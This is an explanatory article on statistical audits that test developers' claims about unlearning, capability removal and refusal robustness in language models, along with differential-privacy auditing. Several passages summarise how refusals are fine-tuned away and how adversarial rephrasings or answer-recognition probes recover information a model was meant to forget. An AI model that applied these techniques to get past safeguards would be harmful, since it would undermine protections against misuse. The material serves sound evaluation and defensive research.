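# Hypothesis-testing audits of safety claims about fine-tuned and unlearned models

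## What developers claim after fine-tuning or unlearning, and what an audit adds

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training it on text. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage. Developers then make smaller adjustments to the weights and claim that the model no longer carries certain data, that it cannot help with some dangerous task, or that it will keep declining harmful requests after other people have modified it. An audit tries to contradict such a claim using a statistical test. An adversary attacks the model, and the auditor reports how strongly the outcome counts against the claim, with a controlled rate of error. Privacy researchers developed this method to test narrower claims, and whether it works for safety claims is a newer question.

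### Fine-tuning, refusals, open weights and unlearning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The two kinds of request can be very similar. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes a defence analyst who asks for a summary of public reporting on a chemical plant accident and then, calling it a training exercise, asks how to cause one. A well-trained model answers the first request and refuses the second, but refusal training does not delete whatever the model would need to answer it.

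That gap matters most once a developer publishes the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model this way on 1 December, partly so that customers could customise it with their own data. Anyone who has the weights can also switch off any filter that came with the model, and can tamper with it, which means changing its weights or internal activations to weaken its safeguards. The developer cannot see this happen or take the model back. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also erode refusals by accident.

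Unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data or a chosen capability no longer affects it. When the target is data, researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and the rest the retain set. Training a new model on the retain set alone would remove the forget set's influence, but it would take roughly as much compute as the original training. Unlearning methods use less compute by editing the existing weights. Some lower the probability of the unwanted answers, and others scramble the model's internal activations on the unwanted topic.

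### Three claims

The first claim is that the data has been forgotten. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for this claim alone, which they define to mean that the edited model is indistinguishable, perhaps within a stated tolerance, from one trained without the forget set. A model trained without a given biography may still get some questions about the person partly right, from other sources or by inference. An edited model that refuses every such question therefore fails the definition, even though it discloses nothing, because it behaves differently from the model trained without the biography.

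The second claim is that a capability is gone. This claim concerns what anyone can get the model to do, so it needs no forget set. Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute made a strong version of it in a University of Oxford announcement (2025), saying that a model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The underlying study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), kept the dangerous material out of pretraining instead of removing it afterwards, but an auditor would have to test the same thing in either case.

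An example from Yoon and colleagues shows how the first two claims differ. Suppose a developer trained a model on mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must now remove them. The edited model no longer answers the questions in that dataset but still solves hard mathematics in general. Whether it has forgotten the data depends on whether a model trained without the traces would have had the same skill. A claim that the skill itself was gone would be false wherever the skill came from, because the model can still solve hard mathematics.

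The third claim is that refusals survive further fine-tuning. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), the attacker has the weights and chooses the data, the training objective and the number of updates. The attack succeeds only if the resulting model complies with harmful requests and is still good at ordinary tasks, so a defence also succeeds if the fine-tuning makes the model useless.

Some developers do not make this third claim. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, on the release of its Inkling models, acknowledges that refusals are not a durable safeguard once the weights are public. The company trained the refusals away itself and reported that the resulting models gave no more help with weapons or cyber tasks than existing open-weight models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a similar exercise from August 2025. The company fine-tuned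 its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of o3, one of its closed models. Both companies are claiming that their models' dangerous capabilities do not exceed those of models already available.

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek will not publish the weights of models in its highest risk tier without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin, and it requires candidates for open-weight release to be tested without the safeguards that protect its online service.

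### The usual evidence

Developers and researchers mostly support these claims with a low score on a benchmark or with an attack that failed.

TOFU, a standard benchmark for the first claim, consists of questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, then make it unlearn a few, called the forget set. They compute a score called Forget Quality, which compares the model's behaviour on the forget set with that of a model that was never trained on those authors. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, found several unlearning methods that scored above 0.91 out of 1. They then had a second language model write and rewrite hostile versions of the same questions, using role play, false authority, multiple choice and other framings. The unlearned models revealed the information in 72.8 to 84.3 percent of responses, compared with 87.5 percent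 for the model that had unlearned nothing.

Those percentages depend on an automated judge, which counted a response as a leak if it scored above 0.2 for revealing the reference answer. When people checked ten of the judge's decisions, they agreed with seven. A model that had never read the biographies would also sometimes score above 0.2 by guessing, and running the same attack on such a model would show how often. Still, the unlearned models leaked at nearly the same rate as the untreated one, and the benchmark score did not reveal this.

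A model can refuse every question in a test and still recognize nearly as many of the answers as before, which a change of question format can reveal. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test. They then took candidate answers from a much smaller model and asked the refusing models about each one, yes or no. When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing models picked it 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.2 percent for the original model. Over all 159 questions, the procedure did no better than using the small model's most common answer, so an attacker would have gained nothing here.

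Failed attacks have a similar weakness. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, says that a defence which only suppresses behaviour holds only against the type of adversary its evaluators assumed. In most published evaluations, according to the survey, that adversary sees only the model's outputs, does not adapt, and asks in ordinary ways. The people who built the defence often choose the attack too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that papers on defences often describe resistance to thousands of hostile training examples, while the best result they know of when a second party attacks is resistance to several hundred training steps.

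### The vocabulary of a test

Suppose a manufacturer claims that at most one in a hundred of its light bulbs is faulty. An inspector who doubts this picks 20 at random and switches them on. The manufacturer's claim is the null hypothesis, the statement that the inspector tries to reject. The inspector decides in advance to reject it if two or more bulbs fail.

If the claim is true, the probability of two or more failures in 20 is at most 1.7 percent. Rejecting a true claim is called a false positive. An inspector who keeps the probability of a false positive to 5 percent or less works at a confidence level of 95 percent. The test is one-sided because only a fault rate above one in a hundred counts against the manufacturer.

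Suppose the true fault rate is five in a hundred. The claim is then false, but a sample of 20 will contain two or more bad bulbs only 26 percent of the time. The other 74 percent of the time, the inspector fails to reject the false claim, which is a false negative. The test's power is the probability that it rejects the claim when the claim is false by a stated amount, here 26 percent. If the inspector tests 200 bulbs and rejects the claim at six failures, the false-positive rate stays below 2 percent and the power rises to 94 percent. But if the true fault rate is only 1.5 in a hundred, the same test of 200 bulbs has a power of about 8 percent.

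As well as a verdict, a count of failures can give a lower bound on the fault rate. If 12 of the 200 bulbs fail, the inspector can say with 95 percent confidence that the fault rate is above roughly 3.5 percent, and can compare that bound directly with the one percent that the manufacturer promised.

A test can also lose power in a way that a larger sample does not fix. If a fault shows only after an hour of use, an inspector who leaves each bulb on for a second would not find it even after testing twenty thousand bulbs. A weak adversary has the same effect in an audit of a model, because more prompts of a kind that never works add almost no power.

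### When a failed attack counts

An attack that fails is evidence for a claim only if it would probably have succeeded had the claim been false. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this into arithmetic. Let $q_1$ be the probability that an attack succeeds against a model that is unsafe, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against one that is acceptable. After a single failed attack, the odds that the model is unsafe change by the factor

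$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, the factor is one ninth, so one failed attempt shifts the odds substantially. If the attack almost never works on any model, both probabilities are near zero, the factor is near 1, and a failure barely changes the odds. A failure is also weaker evidence when the attack "succeeds" against nearly every model, perhaps because the judge is lenient. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.85$, the factor is only two thirds.

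The auditor cannot estimate either probability from the model under test. To estimate $q_1$, the auditor must run the same attack on a positive control, a model known to violate the claim. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report the resulting rate. Sample size also matters, because a model that produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts has a 59 percent chance of producing none on a 520-prompt benchmark.

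TOFU's pass mark has the same problem. Forget Quality is a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the unlearned model and the reference model behaved alike. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the criterion for passing as a p-value above 0.1. This criterion treats a failure to detect a difference as proof of forgetting, and a test with fewer questions is easier to pass because it has less power. The smallest TOFU forget set has 40 questions about two authors.

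An audit could instead put the burden of proof on the developer. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) adds a second null hypothesis to the usual one, namely that the auditor has a strategy that will eventually find a failure. Rejecting this second hypothesis means the model has passed, but only against that auditor's strategy.

### From privacy guarantees to safety claims

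Privacy researchers start from a claim that is easier to test. Differential privacy guarantees that one person's data can change the distribution of a model's outputs only by a bounded amount, given by a parameter ε. An auditor builds an attack that tries to tell apart models trained with and without a given record, measures the attack's errors, and converts them into a lower bound on ε. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) treats a lower bound above the developer's claimed value as empirical evidence of a violation. A weak attack yields a low bound, which neither contradicts the developer's claim nor proves it.

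*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) applies this approach to claims that data has been forgotten. An adversary examines an unlearned model and guesses which batches of data were in the forget set and which the model never saw. Good unlearning should make the two nearly impossible to tell apart. On image and text data, methods with a mathematical proof produced very small lower bounds on ε, consistent with their guarantees. Methods without a proof often produced bounds above 50 or 60. Since ε limits the ratio of two probabilities to $e^{\varepsilon}$, a value of 50 offers no practical protection.

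It is harder for an auditor to do the same for a dangerous capability or for refusals. Sarmasarkar and colleagues had a quantitative definition and could repeat training and unlearning as often as the statistics required. The auditor of a large released model usually has only one set of weights, and developers who say a capability is gone rarely specify how much of it they removed, which attackers the removal should withstand, or what baseline they are using.

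## How a privacy audit turns an attack into a lower bound

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure, not of any one model. The initial weights and the order of the data are random, and a private procedure deliberately adds more noise. Two runs on the same data therefore give different models, so the procedure defines a probability distribution over models for each dataset. The guarantee compares the distributions that two neighbouring datasets produce, where neighbouring means that the datasets are identical except that one includes a person's record and the other doesn't.

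A procedure $M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The guarantee must hold with the two datasets in either order. If ε and δ are both zero, the record has no effect on the distribution of outputs. At ε = 0.1, one probability can exceed the other by about 10 percent. At ε = 1 it can be 2.7 times as large, and at ε = 8 nearly 3,000 times. The parameter δ, which developers often set at one in 100,000, allows for rare outputs that exceed this ratio.

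The usual private training procedure is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, which is the direction to move the weights to fit that example better. DP-SGD shortens any gradient above a fixed length, sums the gradients in a random batch, and adds Gaussian noise before updating the weights. The amount of noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps determine a proven upper bound on ε for a correct implementation, while an audit estimates a lower bound.

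### The trade-off between error rates

Suppose an attacker has two neighbouring datasets and a model trained on one of them, and must guess whether the record that distinguishes them was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference. Any such attack amounts to a set $S$ of models for which the attacker answers "in". Its true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of that answer when the record was in the data, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of the same answer when it was not. These are the two probabilities in the definition, so

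$$\text{TPR}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta .$$

The definition covers every set $S$, so the limit also applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet and to attackers with unlimited computing power. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack that wrongly labels 5 percent of absent records as "in" can correctly label at most 13.6 percent of present ones.

Exchanging the two datasets gives a matching limit on the attack's other error, answering "out" when the record was in:

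$$1-\text{FPR}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,(1-\text{TPR})+\delta .$$

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, state that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if no test on any pair of neighbouring datasets breaks either limit. One attack that breaks a limit is therefore enough to refute a developer's claim. To prove the claim by attacking, an auditor would have to try every test on every such pair.

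Solving the first limit for ε gives the formula at the centre of privacy auditing:

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}} .$$

The formula gives a high lower bound for an attack that is rarely wrong when it labels a record "in", even if it seldom uses that label. An attack that is right 90 percent of the time on both present and absent records shows that ε is at least ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. An attack that labels only 2 percent of present records "in", but mislabels only one absent record in 10,000, shows that ε is at least ln 200, or 5.3, although it is right just 51 percent of the time overall. Researchers therefore usually report an attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate rather than its accuracy.

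### The procedure, step by step

An auditor has to estimate the two rates from a limited number of trials. If an attack produced no false positives in ten trials, the formula would divide by zero with the observed rates and return an infinite ε. The auditor therefore replaces the true positive rate with a lower confidence limit and the false positive rate with an upper one. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the Clopper–Pearson interval is a popular choice for these limits. For $k$ false positives in $n$ trials, its upper limit is the largest rate at which $k$ or fewer would occur with a probability of at least, say, 2.5 percent. The calculation uses exact binomial probabilities, so the stated error rate holds for small samples too.

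A complete audit then has six steps.

1. The auditor chooses two neighbouring datasets, using the developer's own definition of "neighbouring". Some guarantees concern adding or removing a record, and others concern replacing one record with another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same ε is a stronger promise under that definition. An auditor who replaces a record to test a guarantee about removal could reject a true claim.
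2. The auditor plants a canary in one of the datasets. A canary is a record whose presence should be easy to detect in the trained model, such as a photograph of a cat with the label "lorry". The guarantee covers the worst case, so the auditor may pick the most revealing record available.
3. The auditor trains $n$ models with the canary and $n$ without it, with fresh randomness each time.
4. The auditor attacks each model. A common attack measures the model's loss on the canary, meaning how badly the model predicts it, and answers "in" if the loss is below a threshold. The auditor should fix the threshold using separate runs. Trying many thresholds on the same runs and keeping the best one makes the confidence limits invalid unless the auditor corrects for the search.
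5. The auditor counts the true positives and the false positives.
6. The auditor converts the counts into confidence limits, puts these into the formula, and rejects the developer's claim if the result is above the claimed ε.

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models on each side, with δ at one in 100,000. The attack answers "in" for 500 of the models that trained on the canary and for 50 of those that did not. The raw rates are 0.50 and 0.05, and the formula gives ln 10, or 2.30. With 2.5 percent of error allowed for each limit, so that both hold with at least 95 percent confidence, the true positive rate is at least 0.469 and the false positive rate at most 0.065. The lower bound on ε is then

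$$\ln\frac{0.4685-0.00001}{0.0654}\approx 1.97 .$$

This result contradicts a developer's claim of ε = 1 but not a claim of ε = 2, although an auditor who relied on the raw rates would have reported a violation of ε = 2 as well. With the same success rates in only 100 runs per side, the bound would fall to 1.26.

The 95 percent confidence level limits how often an audit produces a bound above the true ε, but not how far the bound may fall below it. The confidence level alone therefore does not justify the claim by Annamalai and colleagues that when an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, users can be assured at some level of confidence that the implementation satisfies it. They note elsewhere that an audit is of little use for finding bugs if it passes implementations that leak twice as much as they should.

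### The ceiling set by the number of runs

Even a perfect attack can support only a limited bound. Suppose the attack recognizes the canary in all $n$ models that trained on it and never answers "in" for the other $n$. The false positive rate could still be slightly above zero. Its upper 95 percent limit is the rate $p$ at which $n$ trials without a false positive would have a probability of 5 percent:

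$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The lower limit on the true positive rate is close to 1, so the largest bound the audit can produce is about

$$\ln\frac{n}{3}.$$

With 1,000 runs a side, the largest lower bound on ε that the audit can report is 5.8. Under the stricter limits of the worked example, the 3 becomes 3.7 and the ceiling drops to 5.6. The ceiling would apply even to a training procedure that published its training data, which would have an infinite ε. The audit could therefore never reject a claim of ε = 8, however badly the implementation leaked. Reaching 8 with a perfect attack takes about 9,000 runs a side, and each further unit of ε multiplies the number of runs by 2.7.

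Counting alone would take more than $10^{22}$ runs to establish a bound of 50, like those Sarmasarkar and colleagues obtained for some unlearning methods. An auditor can only reach such a figure by making an assumption about the distribution of the attack's scores, so the bound is only as reliable as that assumption.

### One training run with many canaries

Training thousands of models is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to get a bound from a single run by planting many canaries at once. The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores each canary, for example by the model's loss on it, then guesses "in" for the canaries the model fits best and "out"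 for those it fits worst, and may abstain on the rest.

To see how the guesses yield a bound, take δ = 0. Before the auditor looks at the model, the odds that a given canary was in the data are even. Differential privacy means that the model can shift those odds by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so each guess is right with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

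The auditor's maximum expected success rate is 50 percent for ε = 0 and 73 percent for ε = 1. If the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 800 are right, then with 95 percent confidence the true success rate is at least 77.8 percent, so ε is at least 1.25. In general, the lower bound is the largest ε that the auditor can reject at the chosen confidence level.

All the guesses concern the same model, so they are not independent trials. Other researchers had already attacked many canaries at once, but without a proof that the resulting bounds were valid. Steinke and colleagues proved validity by considering the canaries one at a time. Even for someone who knows the coin flips for all the earlier canaries, seeing the model changes the odds on the next one by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The chance of reaching any given number of correct guesses is therefore no higher than in independent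 trials with the success rate above. A positive δ adds a small correction. The proof assumes very little about the training procedure, because the randomness it relies on comes from the auditor's coin flips.

The one-run method has the same kind of ceiling as before. If all $r$ guesses are right, the bound is still only about ln($r$/3).

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The proof guaranteed that ε was at most 4, and the audit showed that it was at least 1.8. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5 percent. This was a white-box audit, in which the auditor sees every intermediate version of the weights. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only add records to the training data and examine or query the final model.

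A later version of the method uses f-differential privacy (f-DP), which describes privacy in more detail than a single pair of ε and δ. Such a pair limits an attacker's two error rates with straight lines, but the true trade-off for a procedure that adds Gaussian noise is a curve. f-DP specifies the whole curve, giving the lowest false negative rate that any attack could achieve at each false positive rate. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, describe how Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri use such curves in a one-run audit. The auditor pairs up the canaries, includes one from each pair at random, and afterwards guesses which one it was. For each candidate ε, the auditor calculates whether so many correct guesses would be too unlikely under the corresponding curve. The largest ε that the auditor can reject is the lower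 bound.

These bounds are usually higher, but they depend on choosing the right family of curves. Annamalai and colleagues point out that the correct curve is unknown for many ways of sampling training data, and that several papers report a bound on ε when they tested an f-DP guarantee. They recommend that every audit state which guarantee and which definition of neighbouring datasets it tested.

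### Why one-run bounds can be valid and still far too low

With the right pair of datasets and the best attack, an auditor who keeps adding training runs will eventually get a bound close to the true ε. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) proved in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that adding canaries to a one-run audit does not always bring the bound close to the true ε, even with the best possible attack. They illustrate this with simple procedures that offer no privacy, so the true ε is infinite when δ is zero.

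One of these procedures picks a single record at random and publishes it. The published record loses all privacy, but the auditor learns nothing about the other canaries, so the share of correct guesses approaches one half as the auditor guesses about more of them.

Another procedure publishes the entire dataset with small probability $p$ and otherwise publishes nothing. An auditor with a single run will most likely see nothing, and the auditor's expected share of correct guesses is at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac p2$. For $p = 0.01$, this bound is 50.5 percent.

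In the last example, each record is a 0 or a 1, and the procedure publishes only whether the total is odd or even. Someone who knows every record but one can work out the missing record. Differential privacy is supposed to protect against that person, and a multi-run auditor who holds the rest of the data fixed has the same knowledge. A one-run auditor randomizes all the records at once and does not know any of them, so the published answer does not help them guess any record. Keinan and colleagues call this interference, and find that it remains a large obstacle when auditing DP-SGD, where every canary changes the same weights.

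### Better canaries

The choice of canaries affects how easily an audit can detect each one and how much they interfere with one another. Early one-run audits used randomly chosen training images or mislabeled ones. Boglioni and colleagues instead optimized their canaries. They trained a small model many times, each time with a random half of the canaries. They computed how changing each pixel would affect the outcome of the whole training run, and adjusted the pixels so that the model fitted the included canaries well and the excluded ones badly. They then used these canaries to audit a larger model trained with DP-SGD.

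With 1,000 canaries, black-box access and a guaranteed ε of 8, the f-DP procedure gave an average lower bound of 0.73 on CIFAR-10 for optimized canaries, compared with 0.41 for random images and 0.23 for mislabelled ones. The bounds rose to 1.21 for optimized canaries and 0.69 for random ones when DP-SGD was used only to fine-tune a model already trained on public images without privacy. At ε = 1, optimizing the canaries made no consistent difference. A simpler method suggested by a reviewer, which looks for the images with the largest gradients, did better than the optimized canaries on CIFAR-10 but worse on two other datasets.

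*Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) presents IBIS, a method for directly reducing interference between canaries. IBIS starts with training images that strongly affect the model's score on themselves but only weakly affect its scores on one another. It then adjusts their pixels, with a penalty for canaries that the model represents similarly. In a test without differential privacy, the penalty cut the paper's measure of interference by about a factor of ten. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the attack's true positive rate rose from 11 to 31 percent. IBIS took 1.2 hours to produce its canaries for CIFAR-10, compared with a reported 96 to 120 hours for the method of Boglioni and colleagues.

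The advantage was smaller under differential privacy. The next table gives the average black-box bounds that Dagréou and colleagues report from 15 runs for each type of canary.

| Guaranteed ε | IBIS | Boglioni and colleagues | Mislabelled images | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

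At ε = 10, the better canaries raise the bound more than fourfold over random images, but the best bound is only a tenth of the guaranteed value. It also varies between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. If that spread is typical, an auditor using the best canaries would catch only about half the time a developer who claimed ε = 1 but delivered ε = 10. At ε = 4 and below, the differences between canaries are mostly within the noise.

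Such a gap has two possible explanations, and a black-box audit cannot distinguish between them. The attack may be too weak to find leaks that exist, or the final model may leak less than the proof allows, because the proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model.

More training runs would help with the first problem. Dagréou and colleagues compared IBIS, which uses one run, with a multi-run audit of the same kind of model, again trained without differential privacy. With one optimized canary and 1,288 training runs, the multi-run attack recognized the canary 72 percent of the time at a false positive rate of 5 percent, and took about 170 hours on a graphics processor. IBIS reached 31 percent in 1.3 hours. The percentages are not strictly comparable, since one is a rate over training runs and the other a rate over canaries, but IBIS clearly had much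 less power.

### Efficient, end-to-end and tight

Annamalai and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on auditing and judged audits by three aims. An efficient audit needs only one or two training runs. An end-to-end audit leaves the procedure unmodified and uses only its final output. A tight audit produces a bound close to the true ε. They found audits that met all three aims only for simple procedures, such as adding Gaussian noise to a published statistic.

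Some white-box audits of DP-SGD are tight, but they require the auditor to see inside the training process and often to insert artificial gradients that no real record would produce. End-to-end audits, which use only the final model, are mostly loose. The one exception in the review was tight for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, and it needed many runs. Among one-run audits of DP-SGD, the best lower bound the review found was about 4.5 for a guaranteed ε of 8, even with white-box access.

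*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) raised that figure to 6.7. Earlier one-run methods reduce each canary's score to a guess of "in" or "out", while this method uses the scores themselves. At each training step, the auditor measures how far the noisy update points in the direction of the canary's gradient, then adds up these measurements over the whole run to get the canary's score. A sum of many small noisy terms is approximately Gaussian, so the scores of the included canaries form one bell curve and those of the excluded canaries another. The auditor estimates the mean and spread of each curve, with confidence limits, and calculates the smallest ε consistent with them. With 100 canaries, this gave a higher bound than the earlier methods did with nearly 2,500.

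They also tested whether these bounds were high enough to catch mistakes. They built three faulty versions of DP-SGD, each with a claimed ε of 8, and audited them with 5,000 canaries.

| Implementation | True ε | Bound from counting guesses | Bound from f-DP | Bound from Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise calibrated for half the actual gradient limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
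| Twice as many training steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An auditor rejects the claim when the bound is above 8. The Gaussian method catches all three faults, the f-DP method catches two, and the original method of Steinke and colleagues catches none. The original method could not have rejected the claim, because even 5,000 correct guesses out of 5,000 would have given a bound of only ln(5,000/3), or 7.4. The other two methods can give higher bounds because they assume more about the shape of the trade-off.

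In this experiment, Agrawal and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption by comparing the scores of excluded canaries with the predicted bell curve. The two matched closely except in the extreme tails, where there was little data. The faults they tested also change the position and width of the curves but not their shape. A fault that made the scores non-Gaussian could make the bound too high or too low. Counting guesses avoids this risk, which is a reason to report both numbers.

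### Bugs that auditors have found

Differential privacy is easy to get wrong in code. Annamalai and colleagues cite manual reviews that found most implementations of the sparse vector technique, a well-known algorithm, were not differentially private at all.

In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, which many researchers use for DP-SGD, and found 13 violations. They stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more.

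They examine the program's internal steps rather than relying on attacks on finished models. They argue that a statistical attack on a long chain of data-processing steps needs a prohibitive number of runs, and that a successful attack does not show which step is at fault. Their tool runs the code on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the code on a neighbouring dataset and forces those steps to return the recorded outputs. Everything else in the program should now behave identically. If it does not, private data has leaked into a part of the code that was supposed to be independent of it.

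The tool also compares the inputs to each noisy step. In one example, a program counts the records, doubles the count, and adds enough noise to hide a change of 1. Adding a record changes the doubled count by 2, so the noise is too small. A black-box auditor might need thousands of runs to notice this, whereas the tool detects it after two. When the auditor does not trust a noisy step, the tool samples that step alone many times and estimates its ε statistically, which takes much less computation than rerunning the whole program.

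According to Cebere and colleagues, most violations come from mistakes of this kind in the surrounding code, not from faults in the noise-adding steps. An auditor with access to the source code should therefore inspect that surrounding code first, then attack the trained model to look for leaks they could not find by inspection.

### Auditing a model after its release

All the statistical audits above require the auditor to take part in training, if only to plant canaries. An outside auditor of a released model usually can't, because training has already finished. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes auditing such a model with records known to have been in its training data and others known not to have been.

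The paper compares canary audits to randomized controlled trials in medicine, and its own method to an observational study. When a coin flip decides which canaries go into the training data, the included and excluded groups differ only by chance, so a consistent difference in their scores must come from training. Without this randomization, the groups may have differed from the start. If the training data consists of older news articles and the comparison data of newer ones, a model may predict the older articles better because they resemble other text it was trained on. An attack that exploited this could appear to detect membership when it was only detecting age, and the resulting bound could exceed the true ε. The paper extends the one-run analysis with corrections for such differences. Auditors must then defend the correction as well as the attack, because an error in the correction could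 lead them to reject a true claim.

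## Writing a safety claim as a hypothesis that can be rejected

An auditor can test a claim of differential privacy because the definition specifies which two probabilities to compare and how far apart they may be. The claim "hazardous biology knowledge has been removed" doesn't specify a comparison or a limit. "Knowledge" could mean certain documents or anything the model can explain, and the claim doesn't specify who is asking or how hard they try. If an audit finds a problem, the developer can reply that the claim meant something else.

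A testable safety claim specifies a quantity, a limit on it, and the cases in which the limit holds. Such claims can take four forms: indistinguishability, a rate, a worst case, or a cost.

### Indistinguishability

A developer who claims that a model has forgotten some data is comparing it with a model that never had the data. Sarmasarkar and colleagues use a standard definition, certified unlearning, which borrows the inequality of differential privacy. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the full dataset, $F$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning algorithm. A reference algorithm $R$ trains on the retain set alone. The claim is that for every forget set $F$ and every set $S$ of possible models,

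$$\Pr[U(A(D),D,F)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(D\setminus F)\in S]+\delta ,$$

and that the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. An auditor rejects the claim by telling the two kinds of model apart so reliably that the lower bound on ε exceeds the claimed value.

*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) describes the same claim from the point of view of an adversary who must decide whether retraining or unlearning produced a model. As in f-DP, the developer promises that no test can achieve error rates below a stated curve.

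The definition requires only that some reference algorithm exists, so the developer needs to name one. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, show why the choice matters. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, made it unlearn ten random images by several methods, and tested whether the results were within ε = 0.1 of a retrained model. They also tested models retrained without the ten images but with half as many training steps or a different batch size. The test rejected the models with half the steps every time and those with the other batch size 40 percent of the time, but it rejected two simple methods that only edited the trained model just 10 percent of the time.

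Ribero and colleagues therefore propose a different null hypothesis, that the unlearned model is at least as close to a retrained model as to the original. Their test never rejected this hypothesis for models that were actually retrained, and always rejected it for the two editing methods. The hypothesis is a weaker claim, though, because a model could be slightly closer to the retrained model than to the original and still be far from both.

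Sarmasarkar and colleagues avoid using the reference model. They compare unlearned models that had different forget sets but share a retain set. If two such models are each within ε of the same reference, they must be within 2ε of each other. The auditor can therefore guess which forget set was used, calculate a lower bound from the guesses, and halve it to bound ε. The argument works cleanly only for δ = 0.

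This form of claim is hard to satisfy for large language models because they are trained in several stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that efficient unlearning methods cannot match retraining if they ignore a model's training history, because their results depend on the order of the stages.

### Rate

A rate claim limits how often a model produces harmful output. Let $P$ be a prompt drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $L(P)$ the model's response under stated settings. The criterion $s$ equals 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. The claim is

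$$\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(P),P)=1\big]\;\le\; q .$$

The auditor draws prompts, counts the harmful responses, and rejects the claim if the lower confidence limit on the harmful-response rate is above the claimed maximum, $q$. The same calculation can test a claim about the rate of faulty light bulbs in a batch.

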